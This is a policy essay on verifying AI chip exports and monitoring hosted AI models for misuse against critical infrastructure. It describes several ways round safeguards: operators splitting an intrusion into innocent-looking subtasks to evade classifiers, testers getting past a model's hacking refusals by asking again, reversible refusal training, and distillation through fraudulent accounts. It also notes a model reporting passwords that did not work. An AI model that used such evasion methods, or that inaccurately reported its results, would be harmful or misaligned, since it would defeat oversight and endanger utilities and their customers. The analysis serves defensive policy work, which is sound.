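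Timing a chip's replies can show roughly where it is without a visit or shipment. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a cryptographic key stored inside it, so that another machine can't easily answer in its place. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables take detours and the equipment needs time to respond.

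For a server in Singapore, that result would rule out mainland China, which is well over 1,000 kilometres away, but it would not distinguish Singapore from Malaysia. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within a millisecond or two to exclude China. This is one reason Avellar and Grunewald recommend many servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

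The owner can slow the answer down by routing it along a longer path, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Speeding it up is harder, but a private fibre line can be faster than ordinary internet traffic and mislead an inspector who has calibrated distances to ordinary traffic. The inspector can avoid this by assuming the fastest possible connection. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would widen the circle in the example to about 1,500 kilometres. An attacker might also take over the server itself. The method can't locate a chip that is in a crate or switched off, so an inspector would have to follow up on missing answers as well as suspicious ones.

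Developers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.

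### The alleged dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. Fortune (2026) reported that federal agents had arrested Liaw and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside middleman, while Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked for the company in Taiwan, remained a fugitive. According to BIS, the indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers that went through front companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors did not charge the company itself (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). The following account consists of allegations, not court findings.

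Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China when Commerce Department officials planned to inspect the buyer's stock. The defendants allegedly put non-working copies in their place. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes surveillance footage, cited in the indictment, in which Sun and another man use a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers from genuine boxes and stick them on the copies. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

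If the account is true, the plan exploited the weak points of an ordinary visit: the buyer knew that officials were coming, the officials relied on labels, and at least one person who showed them round was not who he claimed to be. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand, check the labels for tampering, and make sure that the equipment runs. A stronger test is attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in key, which can't be peeled off and moved to another machine as a label can.

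The case also casts some doubt on the "high" rating for on-site inspections. The rating seems reasonable for a surprise visit by a technician who switches the machines on, but less so for an announced visit by an official who checks serial numbers against a list.

### Who has them

A location check can't show who owns or controls a company, so governments rely mostly on exporters' know-your-customer checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose an enhanced version for high-risk sales, in which the exporter would collect the names of the buyer's owners, directors and subsidiaries, the addresses of its data centres, and details of how it plans to use the chips. The exporter would then search government blacklists, such as BIS's Entity List of foreign parties whose purchases need a license, and use commercial databases to look for hidden owners. An accredited auditor could later check whether the exporter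 had done this properly.

These methods depend on the quality of the databases, and a patient buyer can set up a company with no visible link to its real owner. They also mostly cover the first sale, while many chips pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, then to one of many small resellers. Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows of a planned diversion, though American rules forbid exporters from deliberately avoiding such knowledge. If the Supermicro allegations are true, insiders at the exporter were part of the scheme, and an exporter's checks on its customers are weakest against its own insiders.

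Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. These suspicions and press reports do not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

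The two suspicions require different checks. If chips went to China, an inspector with an accurate list could find that they were missing, and timing their replies might show roughly where they had gone. If Chinese companies rented the chips remotely, every chip would be in its rack and pass both tests. The evidence would be in Megaspeed's contracts, customer accounts and payment records. Before the November 2026 rule on remote computing, such rentals may have been legal, so an inspector who found them might have had no violation to report.

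### What the chips are for

Avellar and Grunewald's simplest check on use compares what a customer says it will use chips for with what its business does. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips, for example, would need to explain why. The check can use company registers, annual reports and financial statements, which local auditors are probably best placed to read. But a front company can pass the check by choosing a business that fits its order.

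This weakness is especially bad for attacks on power grids. The most convincing cover for an attacker is a security firm, and no one could tell from the firm's annual report whether it planned to test a utility or attack one.

The other method measures how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the time they ran. For example, 100 H100s that run for 30 days at 40 percent of their maximum of about 989 trillion operations a second perform:

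100 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²³ operations.

A regulator could use this figure to enforce a cap on how much computing a company may rent, but only if cloud companies shared their records, since a customer can spread its work over several of them. The regulator could learn little from it about what the computing was for, because the same 10²³ operations could have trained a translation model or a tool for disabling substations.

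Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power. A cap on computing power would miss someone who rents a single server to attack the grid, as the November rule would. Their "medium" rating for these audits is therefore plausible for limits on computing power, but too generous for a rule about how people use it.

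### Who does the checking

BIS has too few people for much of this. Peters (2026), who runs its enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee in February that his unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and that its resources were "spread thin". Congress has since increased the unit's funding, which Kessler put at $122 million for fiscal year 2026, with 299 positions. Kessler asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027, which would include an increase in enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. BIS as a whole is requesting $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

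More officers would help, but they wouldn't change the scale of the problem. Officers' checks in fiscal year 2025 work out to about 65 for each of the 25 officials now overseas. At that pace, 65 officials could do about 4,200 checks a year for the whole world and every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to chemicals. They would also need better software, since the system BIS uses to track checks can't alert a supervisor when one is overdue.

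Critics doubt that money is the only problem. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. She cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If she is right, BIS has made less use of what its officers and analysts find. She also complained that the average licensing time had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, but BIS reports that it had already reached 60 days in 2024, before the current leadership arrived.

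Avellar and Grunewald would therefore hand much of the work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such system exists yet. The auditors could inspect data centres, direct video walkthroughs and review exporters' customer checks, and BIS could make cooperation with them a condition of a license. They could hire chip technicians and local accountants faster than a government can, and the industry would pay for them.

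Having exporters pay their auditors creates a conflict of interest. Exporters want clean reports, so an auditor that keeps finding smuggled chips may lose the contract to a less thorough competitor. Accreditation helps only if BIS is willing to withdraw it, and BIS can do that only if it knows when an auditor has missed something. It would be better for BIS to assign the auditors and pay them from a common fee, so that exporters can't choose or dismiss them. BIS officers could then revisit a random sample of the same sites without warning. This would still require government inspectors, but far fewer than if they did every check.

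### Checking a hosted model

A pre-license check for hosted access can work much as it does for goods. In the earlier example of a Danish security firm that wants to test a Portuguese grid operator's systems, an officer could visit the firm and confirm that the named employees work there.

After the license takes effect, an inspector visiting the firm would find only some laptops, because the model runs in the provider's data centre, on chips that may be serving thousands of other customers at once. An inspector could count those chips, verify their keys and time their replies, but would learn only that the provider has the computers it claims to have.

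The closest equivalent to a post-shipment visit is examining the provider's records. If the license names the employees and the systems they may test, an inspector can look for requests from other people or about other systems. The inspector would have to come soon after the requests were made, because a provider that keeps requests for only 30 days can't show what the firm did before that. The inspector would also need a way to check that the records are complete, since the provider may not want to reveal its own mistakes.

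Random sampling is also less effective at finding misused accounts than at finding missing chips. An inspector can discover that a chip is missing by asking to see it, but can recognise a misused account only by reading and understanding its requests. If 5 percent of licensed accounts were misused and a reviewer recognised misuse half the time, examining 60 random accounts would uncover at least one case about 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if the reviewer always recognised it. On a public model, attackers might hold one account in ten thousand, and a sample of 60 would include one of them only about 0.6 percent of the time. Inspectors would therefore have to select accounts by what customers ask the model to do, and they depend on the provider for that.

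## Monitoring use from the provider's side

A company that runs a hosted model can check who its customers are and refuse to serve certain regions, as an exporter of milling machines can. It can also screen every request and answer automatically, keep a log, have staff review suspicious accounts, cut a customer off within minutes, and tell the authorities what the customer was doing. Anthropic already does all of this under its usage policy, the contract terms listing prohibited uses, and OpenAI has a similar system. No international rule requires such monitoring, so each company decides what to look for and how closely.

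### One request under the draft rule

Suppose the customer who claims to be a student asks a hosted model to map all the internet-facing equipment of one regional utility. When he opened his account, the provider checked where he seemed to be connecting from. If an account appears to resell access or to operate from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, Anthropic can require the customer to prove his identity and ban him if he fails.

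According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual has to show a physical passport, driving license or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for this only in certain situations, so it might never have asked the supposed student. Even a successful check wouldn't show who employs him, and it might not show his citizenship, since a driving license usually doesn't. These checks would therefore only partly have helped Anthropic comply with the June order.

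A classifier checks the request before the model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that these checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text the customer never typed can trigger them. If a request to Opus 5 looks like offensive hacking, an older model answers instead, as with Fable 5. The system can also stop an answer partway through. The student's request might pass, because a utility's own engineers need the same map.

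The provider then stores the request and the answer. Anthropic keeps them beyond its usual 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation. The next day the student asks which of the devices run outdated software, and then how to log in to one. Each question has an innocent explanation, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. The provider's software adds up the warning signs and passes the account to a human reviewer.

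Under the draft rule, the provider now has to inquire. The reviewer questions the student and, if he says the utility knows about the work, calls the utility. If he has no good answer, the provider suspends the account, preserves the records, and warns the utility and the authorities. The student can appeal, and a different reviewer should decide the appeal.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A determined attacker will have a more convincing cover story than the student. In 2025, a spying campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Their software divided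 each intrusion into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

In one typical sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, then developing and carrying out an attack on it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to use stolen passwords or take data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this on the number and timing of the requests, which at the peak came several times a second, too fast for a person to type. The estimate is the company's reading of its own logs, and outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't measure how much of the model's work succeeded. The model sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to verify its results.

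Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity lasted so long. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying the affected organisations and working with the authorities. The overall pattern was visible even though the operators had hidden their purpose well in each request. That is encouraging for a rule about purpose, though someone working slowly against a single utility would leave a much fainter pattern.

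Asking for proof of permission might have exposed the operators sooner. A real testing firm could show a contract with each client, and these operators would have needed about thirty contracts, some from government agencies. They told the model they were doing such testing, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone checked this with the supposed clients.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among criminals, political activists and lone individuals. Intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the charging current of customers' home electric-car chargers. Anthropic also caught a customer who was using Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence buyers through a third country. His requests for price quotes and lists of suppliers seemed routine, but he also used the model to write briefings that openly described the plan as a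 way round European trade controls. A machine-tool maker would be very unlikely to see a buyer's internal plan for diverting its goods.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is forbidden. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the permitted ones.

True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

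False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If each flag took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than a thousand full-time reviewers. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be a thousand times lower, at about one in a million. Developers can reduce false alarms by making a classifier less sensitive, but then it misses more violations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes balancing false alarms against missed violations as slow work that takes repeated adjustment.

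Reviewing accounts instead of single requests helps a great deal, because an attacker rarely stops at one request. Suppose 10 million accounts send about ten requests each in a day, except for five attackers, who each send 20 forbidden requests. The provider reviews only accounts with at least three flags that day. All five attackers will almost certainly reach three. If false alarms occur at random, an honest account has about a one in eight million chance of reaching three, so the provider would also review roughly one honest account a day. The method would still catch most attackers if the classifier were much worse at recognising single requests, as it probably would be with operators who split up their work. If it caught only one forbidden request in five, each attacker would still get at least three flags about 79 percent of the time.

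In practice, false alarms mostly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts belong to security professionals and students, and the classifier flags a fifth of their requests. On any given day, about 3,200 of them would reach three flags, and the five attackers would be hard to find among them.

Suppose the provider has vetted nine in ten of these people and recorded which systems they may test. It can ignore flags on their accounts as long as they test only those systems, which leaves about 330 accounts to review. At an hour per account, about 40 reviewers could handle them, and about one account in 66 would belong to an attacker. The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider has to identify its honest customers if it wants to catch attackers.

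This method misses attackers who spread their work over many days or accounts. Comparing requests over several weeks would catch more of the slow attackers, but only if the provider keeps its logs. An account's history can also mislead a reviewer because it may mix several people's work. Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and he returned within days.

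A provider can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Switching an honest customer to a weaker model does little harm, so the classifier that triggers the switch can be fairly sensitive. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. Closing an account does more harm, and reporting someone to the police can do a great deal of harm, so both should require stronger evidence.

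The draft rule requires a provider to inquire once it has seen suspicious facts. Because more than 99.9 percent of flags are false alarms, a single flag isn't enough to trigger that duty, but several flags on one account, all concerning the same utility, probably are. Courts should therefore punish a provider that never adds up its flags by account, or ignores the accounts that look worst, but not one that fails to read 100,000 flags a day.

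### Bans, appeals and reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is too many to investigate individually, so software presumably makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, along with repeated violations of the usage policy. Bans for hacking seem to be a tiny part of the total. For a study of attackers' methods, Anthropic used 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse over a whole year. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts.

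About 398,000 banned users appealed in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 percent of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent. The higher percentage could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because most banned users never appeal, including some who did nothing wrong.

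Providers already have a routine for reporting child abuse material. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material. In 12,614 of these, software had matched an uploaded file to the digital fingerprint of a known image. Such a match needs little judgement, so a company can report it quickly and in a standard form. No comparable collection of fingerprints exists for attacks on power grids, and a report about such an attack would have to explain why the provider thinks the customer is lying.

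### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen restrictions for customers who pass a check. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from limiting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) used a published software flaw to illustrate three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write an attack on the flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the attack and a test server to try it on. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, also builds a tool for attacking a live address, though in the example it ran the attack only on the test server. According to OpenAI, this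 model is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable. The customer types in the address, so the model's operator needs some other way to confirm that the owner of the system at that address agreed to the attack.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers. Anthropic bans physical damage, extortion and denial-of-service attacks in all of them.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Target time for a decision |
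|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

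The Danish firm that wants to test a Portuguese grid operator would probably need Specialized Access, and a separate approval because it works for a client. Specialized Access resembles the license described earlier, but a private company grants it. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test "these types of systems". The draft rule is stricter, since it requires the operator's written permission for the work itself. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, so American officials might learn which foreign power systems were about to be tested. The program's terms don't give Denmark or Portugal any part in the decision.

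Vetting a company doesn't ensure that only its employees use the account. Anthropic reports that criminals stole a customer's API key, a code that lets a program use the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Their requests would have seemed to the provider to come from the customer. Anthropic now requires organisations at all three tiers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't accept long-lived keys even at the lowest tier.

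Under Project Glasswing, a more selective arrangement, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power and water companies, all of which had to meet its security requirements first. It also admitted that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for releasing such a model to the public. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The announcements don't show whether it had finished adequate safeguards very quickly or lowered its standard.

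A provider can also sell the results of a powerful model's work without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5 scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't give the model other instructions. Attackers would still find a list of unrepaired flaws useful, so the provider needs to be sure that the customer owns the code. This kind of service may be all that many utilities need, and it leaves the provider much less to monitor.

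### Objections to monitoring

Monitoring software checks everything customers write, including things they would tell nobody else. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users worried about what would happen to their documents. Providers can address such worries by limiting who sees the data. A contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train models on them. Forrester notes that Anthropic logs employees' access to requests stored under the 30-day rule.

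These limits protect customers from careless or curious employees but are weaker against governments. An American agency can ask a provider to preserve a customer's data for 90 days, though Anthropic points out that the request alone doesn't oblige it to hand anything over. A state that hunts dissidents would welcome a treaty that made providers keep everyone's questions. States should therefore keep the required storage short and forbid using the logs for anything except enforcing the listed prohibitions. A state could ignore that ban, which is a strong reason not to store full requests for years.

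Companies also worry about their secrets. A bank that uses a model on its own code doesn't want another company to store that code for 30 days. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from mandatory storage after business customers objected. Its new system will instead leave the data on computers the customer controls, where Anthropic's software will monitor it. OpenAI has described similar technology, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

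This seems a fair compromise for a bank that wants to comply, but it works less well if the customer is the attacker, because he then controls the computers that hold the evidence. Anthropic found that the platform serving researchers in unsupported countries had hidden its traffic behind a service that stored no data. A sensible rule would allow customer-held logs only for organisations the provider has vetted. It would also require the software to send the provider a flag and a sealed copy of suspicious requests before the customer could delete them.

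There is good evidence that monitoring also harms legitimate researchers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers withheld their unpublished questions because Anthropic would have stored them. Providers reply that researchers can apply for vetted access. Anthropic goes further for advanced biology, saying that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent and that vetting is the only safe way to offer the strongest abilities.

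Vetting works best for researchers who already have credentials. Under Anthropic's program, an individual can join only the lowest tier. To join the middle tier, a small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A good researcher working alone, or in a country where few people hold those certificates, may be unable to qualify. A public body could help by vouching for such people, and providers could give them supervised access for a single project.

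The hardest objection to answer is that providers judge their own customers. A provider loses money when it bans a large customer, so it may prefer not to look closely. It may also be too harsh with a small one. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw vetted access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those who are excluded. No common standard exists, so one company may reject a researcher whom another accepts.

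Providers can point to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and British government institutes looked for weaknesses in its safeguards. Such tests show whether a filter works, but not whether the company treated a given customer fairly or ignored warnings about a profitable one. Checking that would require an auditor who can read a sample of closed cases, including those where the provider decided to do nothing. Customers would also need a way to appeal to someone the provider doesn't employ.

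### Records that an international rule would need

Each provider also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that their activity is seldom limited to one platform. Someone could use one company's model to survey a utility and another's to write the attack. Anthropic already shares findings with other AI companies and with governments, but the recipients can combine such reports reliably only if the records have the same form.

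| Record | Minimum content |
|---|---|
| Customer | Name, country, owners, how the provider verified them, and whether the customer resells access |
| Permission | The owner of the systems, which systems the customer may test, the dates, and how the provider confirmed the permission |
| Flag | Time, account, model, the prohibition concerned, the classifier's version, and what the system did |
| Requests and answers | Full text for a short fixed period, and longer only for cases under investigation |
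| Review | The evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, how long it took, and the result of any appeal |
| Report | Whom the provider warned, when, and what they replied |
| Totals | Requests, accounts, flags, reviews, confirmed cases and reversed bans for the same period |

Providers should keep the full text for the shortest time because it is the most sensitive of these records. They can keep the other records longer, because a regulator can use them to check whether a provider followed up on its flags without having to read what every customer wrote. How a foreign government could verify that the records are genuine is a separate problem.

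Without the totals, nobody can compare two providers. Anthropic publicly reports switches to a weaker model by session, bans by account and reversals by appeal, so an outsider can't work out how often its screening is wrong. A provider could also make its classifier look better by counting requests in one report and accounts in the next. States would therefore have to agree on the units and on a set of test requests, some forbidden and some harmless, that every provider must run through its filters. They would need to keep the test requests secret and replace them often, since a provider that knew them in advance could train its classifier to pass.

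## Published, stolen and imitated models

A provider can screen requests and close accounts only while the weights stay on its own machines. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, anyone with a copy can use the model to survey a power grid without opening an account, and nobody can revoke the copy. A rival company can also reproduce much of what a model does without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

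### Publication

SIPRI notes that export controls generally do not cover software and information "in the public domain." American dual-use rules treat software or technology as published, and therefore exempt, once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The exemption protects scientific publishing and avoids the impossible task of licensing every reader of a journal. ECCN 4E091, the abandoned American control on model weights, covered only unpublished weights.

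Because of the exemption, a developer might need a license to send the weights of a powerful hacking model to one Danish security firm, but not to put the same file on a public website, where any attacker could download it. The draft rule on critical infrastructure mostly doesn't cover publication either.

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to build safeguards into its weights. The usual method is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In August 2025 researchers from AISI, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and other institutions reported on a more durable method. They removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data, so that their small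 models never learned the material. The models then resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information included in a request, so an attacker with a search engine could supply much of what was missing.

Filtering training data would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out certain virology papers and still sell a good programming model, but repairing grid-control software requires knowledge of how it fails. Developers of the strongest open-weight models don't seem to be trying very hard to prevent their use for hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

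After a model is published, the developer and other websites can take it down, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Regulators can still oversee companies that run published models for paying customers. The draft rule covers hosted access no matter who trained the model, so these companies would have the same duty as Anthropic or OpenAI to inquire about suspicious requests. An attacker could avoid these companies by running the model on his own chips.

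### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States once tried to control encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the early 1990s strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a license from the State Department. For ordinary commercial software, officials generally allowed keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used roughly 120 workstations to try possible values and found a key in eight days.

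In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program with much longer keys, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. Meanwhile the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code but ruled that a disk with the same code needed a license. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this distinction to ship the program's code to Europe as printed books, more than 6,000 pages long, and volunteers there scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

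In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that encryption source code is constitutionally protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government changed the rules to let people publish such code online after notifying officials. Publication was one reason for the change, and another was heavy lobbying by American software companies, which feared losing sales to foreign competitors with stronger products. The controls kept the encryption in much mass-market software weak for several years, though this probably hurt ordinary users more than spies or criminals, who could get PGP.

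Published weights are as hard to recall as PGP was, but much harder to run. PGP worked on a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model in memory takes at least 18 of these chips. Controls on computing power could therefore limit how many people use such a model at once, or how many networks one group attacks in parallel. They would do little to prevent a single attack, because 18 chips are easy to rent and fall far below the threshold in the November rule.

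Leading AI models are also much harder to make than encryption software. A single programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so few companies have one to publish. To stop encryption from spreading in the 1990s, officials would have had to keep every capable programmer from sharing code. A limit on publishing weights would need perhaps a dozen developers to cooperate, though several are in China. An American court might also find weights easier to regulate than source code, because people don't learn from trillions of numbers by reading them, as programmers do with each other's code. That use of code was important to Bernstein's argument that it is protected speech.

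### Theft

Stolen weights are in one respect more dangerous than the hosted model, because the classifiers that block dangerous requests are separate systems. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have the model without most of its safeguards.

Providers can make theft harder by limiting which employees can copy the weights, requiring two people to approve each copy, and capping how fast data can leave the network. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to send at one gigabit per second but 13 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff more time to notice the transfer. The cap does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

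The best-known leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which can help a company trace a leak but not recover the file.

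A license to transfer model weights should set security standards for the recipient, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security's validated end-user program does for data centres that buy chips. The law should also state that a leak does not count as publication. Otherwise, a thief could post a model online and argue that export controls no longer applied to it.

After a theft, the provider's most useful step is to warn the government and the operators of vulnerable systems, because the provider knows better than anyone what the model can do. It can only do this if it knows about the theft, and an intelligence service that steals weights has good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model on its own computers.

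### Distillation

Distillation is a normal technique in which developers train a smaller, cheaper model on a large model's answers to many questions. A rival can do the same through customer accounts, although the large American providers forbid it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

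Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of a much larger campaign. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers the operators had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

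The earlier Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily reach. A provider that reviews accounts one at a time would probably miss such a campaign. Anthropic instead looks for signs that accounts are connected, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and thousands of variations on the same narrow request. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies, which made their campaigns harder to recognise because the questions came from ordinary users.

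Identity checks have limited effect. Uren describes a gray market that sells people in China access to American models. Its resellers supply foreign telephone numbers and forged identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Students and programmers use the same services as AI companies and often pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The resellers can afford this partly because they exploit free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers, who can therefore obtain training data without opening accounts themselves.

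In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published joint advice on countermeasures, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, compare activity across companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky because some suspects will be innocent. A grid operator whose account looked unusual might receive slightly wrong security advice and never find out. Refusing openly would be safer for honest customers, although it would also alert distillers that the provider had noticed them.

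The agencies say that six Chinese companies have made distillation the core of their development strategy and that the Chinese government is probably aware of it. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and the advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release them until August and September 2025. The agencies also cite "billions of tokens", which is small compared with the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2. A small set of excellent examples can matter a great deal in the last stages of training, so distillation may well have saved these companies time and money, but it is unlikely to have replaced the rest of their work.

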